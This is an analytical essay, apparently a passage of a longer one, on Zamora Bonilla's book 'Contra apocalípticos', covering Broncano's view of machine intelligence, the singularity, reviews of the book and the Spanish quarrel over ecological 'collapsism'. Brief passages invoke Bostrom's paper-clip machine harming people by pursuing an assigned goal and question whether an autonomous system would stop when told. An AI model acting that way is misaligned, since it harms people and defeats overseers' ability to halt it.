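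The lowest grade comes from the English philosopher Gareth Evans. Someone who can think that John is happy, and who knows what sadness is, can also think that John is sad. Broncano accepts that language models appear to do this, though he would like to see them tested on images and physical objects. At the second grade, concepts connect with bodily skills and emotions. He thinks people draw on their whole physiology, including hormones, when they judge that only one explanation makes sense. The third grade requires a subject, who can tell in advance that a task is too hard and who has an order of values. The highest grade is experience in the full sense, which a person makes part of a life story that includes a past, a future and other people's voices.

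This describes what human beings have and chatbots lack far more richly than a remark about artificial consciousness does. But Broncano concedes a lot when he supposes that a machine reaches the second grade, absorbs all human knowledge and solves problems that human brains cannot solve. He says this would be astonishing but still not the singularity. That distinction would do little to reassure a government worried about such a machine. Bostrom's danger doesn't require the upper grades either. Broncano is right that an agent with its own values differs from an instrument, but the paper-clip machine does its damage by pursuing a goal that somebody else gave it.

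He next argues against technological determinism, the belief that an invention determines its own future. Engineers in ancient Alexandria knew about steam power, but it had little effect on the world until the nineteenth century. Nothing in Carl Benz's 1886 patent for a motor car required cities full of asphalt and private cars. Inventions spread when people find uses for them and rebuild their surroundings to suit, and nobody can predict the result from the design. This is a strong objection to anyone who gives a date such as 2045. It is weaker against self-improvement inside a laboratory, where the company that builds the system is also its first user and needs no new public infrastructure.

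Broncano also thinks the creativity of these machines remains largely human, because they depend on people's questions and corrections and on the texts and images people have made. A brain, by contrast, sets problems for itself. His example is Monet, who worked within a world of colour he had created and kept correcting it.

### The verdict of 2021 in late 2026

Broncano was describing systems of GPT-4's generation, and newer ones need much less help. Coding agents take an instruction, write a program, run it and correct their own errors without a user's help at each step. A person still sets the task, so Broncano's point about brains that set their own problems still holds.

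This strengthens the claim that machines will match human ability, at least in software. Other intellectual work may be harder to measure or automate.

Self-improvement has also begun, in a supervised form, since AI companies use their models to help write the software behind the next ones.

Growth with a fixed doubling time is very fast but never becomes infinite. For that, the doubling time has to shrink. If one doubling of ability took four months, the next two, then one and so on, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. No physical process can do this, so Diéguez's levelling-off would have to come at some point. But people who expect an "intelligence explosion" need only a few of these shortened doublings before growth levels off.

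Informed people disagree about whether superintelligent machines will arrive. According to Diéguez, Bostrom expects superintelligence to arrive suddenly. Diéguez thinks such scenarios rest more on visions of the future than on data, but he accepts that nobody has shown superintelligence to be impossible. If he is right, the singularity is a poorly supported forecast, which is a milder verdict than Zamora Bonilla's "absurdity".

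The progress in software doesn't weaken Zamora Bonilla's scepticism about consciousness or uploading. It doesn't settle the question of control either. A system that can work alone for longer can do more harm if its goal is wrong, but how long it can work doesn't show whether it will stop when someone tells it to.

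## How did Spanish reviewers and philosophers receive the book?

Few people seem to have reviewed *Contra apocalípticos*. The only substantial review that is easy to find is Francisco Molina Artaloytia's favourable two-page notice, published in *Asclepio* in 2024, three years after the book. Hostile reviews, press interviews and replies from environmentalists, animal advocates or posthumanists are hard to find, though some may exist. In January 2023, Ernesto Castro offered Zamora Bonilla's attitude to progress as a possible way out of a quarrel among Spanish environmentalists.

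### A review from the author's own university

Molina Artaloytia reads the book as a work of "unmasking", a term he takes from the Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking. To unmask an idea is to show what purpose it serves for the people who hold it, so that it loses its authority even if nobody has shown it to be false. He thinks the mask here is a claim to moral superiority, almost a moral "monotheism", found in some forms of environmentalism and animal advocacy, and especially in posthumanism.

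He describes the trick with a Spanish saying about pulling the embers towards one's own sardine. People take a real problem, often a vague and uncertain one, and use it to argue for the philosophy, ideology or religion they already had. An opponent of capitalism might treat every heatwave as proof that they were right all along. Molina Artaloytia classes this as confirmation bias and says the book considers why such a bias might be useful, with each person defending their own position and leaving others to criticise it. He adds his own view that this division of labour works badly once a school of thought becomes sectarian.

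"Unmasking" is a good name for Zamora Bonilla's account of why collapse fascinates people. But Molina Artaloytia also praises him for showing that extreme theories have unacceptable consequences, which is ordinary refutation. If a doctrine of animal rights implies something that nobody can accept, that counts against the doctrine whatever its defenders' motives are. Readers need to know whether each chapter is explaining why people hold a view or arguing that the view is wrong.

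The review also approves of the book's relativism, which it calls "weakened" because the relativism does not extend to what exists or what people can know. Zamora Bonilla does accept objective truths outside morality, but the description understates his moral relativism, since he denies that there are any values at all.

Molina Artaloytia compares the book to "Neither black nor white, grey", a chapter against philosophical extremism by the philosopher of science Ulises Moulines. The comparison fits, because Zamora Bonilla criticises only the extreme versions of environmentalism and animal advocacy. The review doesn't raise the obvious objection that what counts as extreme depends on what most people currently think. In 1750 the immediate abolition of slavery was an extreme position, and the moderate position was to treat slaves less cruelly. A defender of animals will say that we are now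 making the same mistake about pigs.

Reviewers praise the book most warmly for its teaching. Molina Artaloytia finds the chapters self-contained but well connected, and the style "highly didactic". He recommends the book to any citizen who would like a "philosophical bath" in current affairs. In a passage on animals, he also says that Zamora Bonilla takes great care to avoid a disparaging tone. That may be true of the chapters on animals, but it is harder to believe of the part on posthumanism, where one chapter title calls the singularity an absurdity and another mocks "L'Oréal rights", after the cosmetics slogan "because I'm worth it".

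The review's only sentence on artificial intelligence describes the singularity as speculation about supermachines whose "intelligent" processes would tend towards infinity through a kind of feedback. This suggests the chapter is at least partly about runaway self-improvement, but Molina Artaloytia doesn't report what Zamora Bonilla says against it.

Molina Artaloytia works at UNED, as Zamora Bonilla does. His praise may be sincere, and academics in a small field often review people they know. But he raises almost no objection to a book that attacks three large movements, so his review is a better guide to the book's contents than to the quality of its arguments.

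### What a critical review would have to examine

A critic would first ask who holds the positions the book attacks. Oscar Horta, one of Spain's best-known animal ethicists, is a natural test. Lariguet (2019), an Argentine philosopher, begins his discussion of Horta's *Un paso adelante en defensa de los animales* by saying that, if he has understood it, he and a great many other people are immoral. Horta wants people to stop killing animals as well as mistreat them less, which means they would no longer eat, hunt, fish or wear them, or use them for entertainment.

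Zamora Bonilla's "extreme animalist" holds the stronger view that animals and people have exactly the same rights. A person can refuse to kill a pig for bacon without believing that pigs have a right to public health care, so an argument against exact equality does not refute Horta's practical demand. Zamora Bonilla does address weaker demands when he describes veganism as an empty gesture, but a critic would have to test whether that response is enough.

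The critic would also have to check the economics of climate change. Molina Artaloytia mentions Zamora Bonilla's grounding in economics but hardly discusses the five chapters on climate, one of which is titled "How much money are we talking about?". The answer depends heavily on how much weight one gives to losses in the distant future. Economists usually discount them by a fixed percentage a year. A loss of 1,000 euros in eighty years counts as about 20 euros today at a rate of 5 per cent, but about 450 at 1 per cent. Two economists could agree about the physical damage and still disagree by a factor of more than twenty about what it is worth paying now to prevent it. A critic would want to know which rate the book's figures are based on, and how the book accounts for the small chance of very severe warming.

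A critic would also ask how the chapter on "the superior moral dignity of the human being" fits with the book's relativism.

### Television and a sceptics' magazine

UNED's television programme featured the book in September 2021. The sceptics' magazine El Escéptico then carried Zamora Bonilla's short article on the fascination of the apocalypse in its 2021 yearbook. Neither is evidence of how independent readers judged the book, since UNED employs him and he wrote the article himself.

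El Escéptico suited Zamora Bonilla because its readers are used to asking why people believe things on poor evidence. One of the two state-funded research projects behind the book was about the epistemology of fake news, and the book has a chapter on that subject. But he gave the magazine's readers only the psychological part of his case. He told them that he had chosen the topic mainly because of the book's publication, and that he would not summarise the book.

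The publisher's description makes the opposition sound bigger. It opens with the claim that the idea of a doomed civilisation prevails in the "collective imagination", and it attributes the moral diagnosis of the coming collapse to "numerous intellectuals". This casts Zamora Bonilla as a dissenter, as does Molina Artaloytia's closing praise for a perspective uncensored by political correctness. But defending science, economic growth and democracy is hardly a dissident position in Spain, though it may be in some university departments.

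### The quarrel over collapsism

A year after the book came out, two Spanish environmentalists argued in public about whether their movement had become too gloomy. Jorge Riechmann, a philosopher and poet, posted observations on "collapsism" on his blog on 11 October 2022 and added notes on 1 November. Emilio Santiago Muiño, an anthropologist and a member of the left-wing green party Más Madrid, answered on 1 and 3 November in two posts titled "We have no right to collapsism".

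Bonilla Suárez reports how Castro described the two sides at the January 2023 course, warning that the report is "a summary of a summary". In this account, Riechmann leads the collapsologists. He proposes a "barefoot environmentalism" and a "veganism of poverty", and puts his hope in the ethical transformation of individuals, because he thinks that adding some ecology to capitalism will not prevent the end. Santiago Muiño and his allies put their hope in politics. They favour populist methods and something like a Green New Deal, a large programme of public investment in clean energy and jobs. Their critics accuse them of reducing everything to elections and to a division between friends and enemies.

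Cerdan Heredia similarly distinguishes "resistant degrowth" from the Green New Deal, and adds the "environmentalism of the poor" as a third, less Eurocentric position.

Riechmann objects to the word "collapsism". *A propósito de 'Contra el mito del colapso ecológico'*, from Mexico's national university (UNAM), summarizes his reply to Santiago Muiño's later book. According to this summary, he thinks the quarrel is really about pessimism, which he says his opponents dislike because it loses elections, rather than about whether societies may collapse. He complains that they have used "collapsism" to translate the English "doomerism", which names a mood, and so have discredited people who are making a forecast. Zamora Bonilla's word "apocalyptic" is open to the same complaint, since it also covers both a forecast and an attitude.

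The two men also mean different things by collapse. Santiago Muiño defines it as a failed state, a country whose government can no longer keep order or provide basic services. This makes the idea easier to test, and it makes collapse something that happens to one country at a time. Riechmann replies that the definition makes sense only from within the privileges of neocolonial domination, and he considers calling ecological collapse a myth close to denialism. He is surely right that a definition can leave out a disaster. If harvests failed across several continents but every government kept control of its capital, a great many people would die without any state having failed. But without some definition of this sort, nobody can say what would show that collapse had not happened.

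To support his worries, Riechmann cites a March 2022 editorial in *Nature* that defended *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report to the Club of Rome. The editorial holds that researchers now agree that human activity has irreversible effects on the environment, but still disagree about solutions, especially those that would curb economic growth. It is good evidence that the worry is respectable, but it doesn't predict collapse.

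Santiago Muiño doesn't dispute the damage, but in a 2023 article he argues, in the words of the Green European Journal, that climate pessimists "bend scientific evidence to their narrative" and overlook how unpredictable societies are. His book of the same year, *Contra el mito del colapso ecológico* ("Against the Myth of Ecological Collapse"), opens with a chapter on how environmentalism gave up on the future. UNAM's *Cuando el ecologismo renunció al futuro*, a summary of that chapter, says that environmentalists have gradually resigned themselves to the end, and mentions Riechmann's view that the ecosocialist and ecofeminist revolutions should have happened long ago. Santiago Muiño takes the stakes as seriously as Riechmann does, writing that people can win back lost labour rights later, whereas an ecological defeat now would be irreversible.

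### Zamora Bonilla as a way out

In his own talk, "Philosophy in the face of human extinction", Castro suggested two ways to move past the dispute by reframing it. The first was Zamora Bonilla's advice to worry less about continued progress without denying climate change.

This puts Zamora Bonilla close to Santiago Muiño on the likelihood of collapse. Both think that believers in collapse fit the evidence to a story, but they disagree about activism. Zamora Bonilla makes fun of activists who think they live at a decisive moment, whereas Santiago Muiño's politics depends on millions of people believing that the next few elections matter enormously. If Santiago Muiño is right about an irreversible defeat, those elections do matter, and the activists are right that the moment is decisive, though the belief may also flatter them.

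Zamora Bonilla is further from Riechmann, though on one point they are closer than the book suggests. Someone who has stopped worrying about whether progress continues has less reason to insist on continued growth, and advocates of degrowth have been asking people to stop insisting on it. But Riechmann distrusts growth because he thinks the planet can't sustain it, while Zamora Bonilla, as Castro presents him, only wants people to be less anxious about whether progress lasts.

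Zamora Bonilla and Riechmann also disagree about the present. Zamora Bonilla counts falling violence and the spread of democracy among the proofs of progress. Riechmann's later essay, *Sobre ambientalismos de lujo y ecologismos de emergencia*, lists the continual murders of women by men, ethnic cleansing in Gaza, liberal democracies consuming themselves, and the deadly response of rich countries to migration. These examples can't refute a two-century trend, but they can make a reader doubt that it is continuing, which is the doubt Castro suggests people worry about less.

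The suggestion does not help with the practical side of the dispute. Cerdan Heredia discusses the scarce materials that new energy systems need and the "sacrifice territories" damaged in supplying them. A regional government can take a calm view of progress and still not know whether to allow a mine or cover a valley with solar panels. Riechmann and Santiago Muiño would at least offer it advice, though their advice would probably differ.

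Castro's alternative was to consider that humanity may already have ended, at least for some ways of being human. He took the idea partly from the Belarusian writer Svetlana Alexievich, whose 2013 book describes the end of *Homo sovieticus*, the kind of person the Soviet Union had formed. Millions of people outlived that world. This gives some support to Zamora Bonilla's calm, because it shows that a civilisation "as we know it" can end without everyone in it dying, though this would not have consoled many of those who lost their savings, work and country within a few years.
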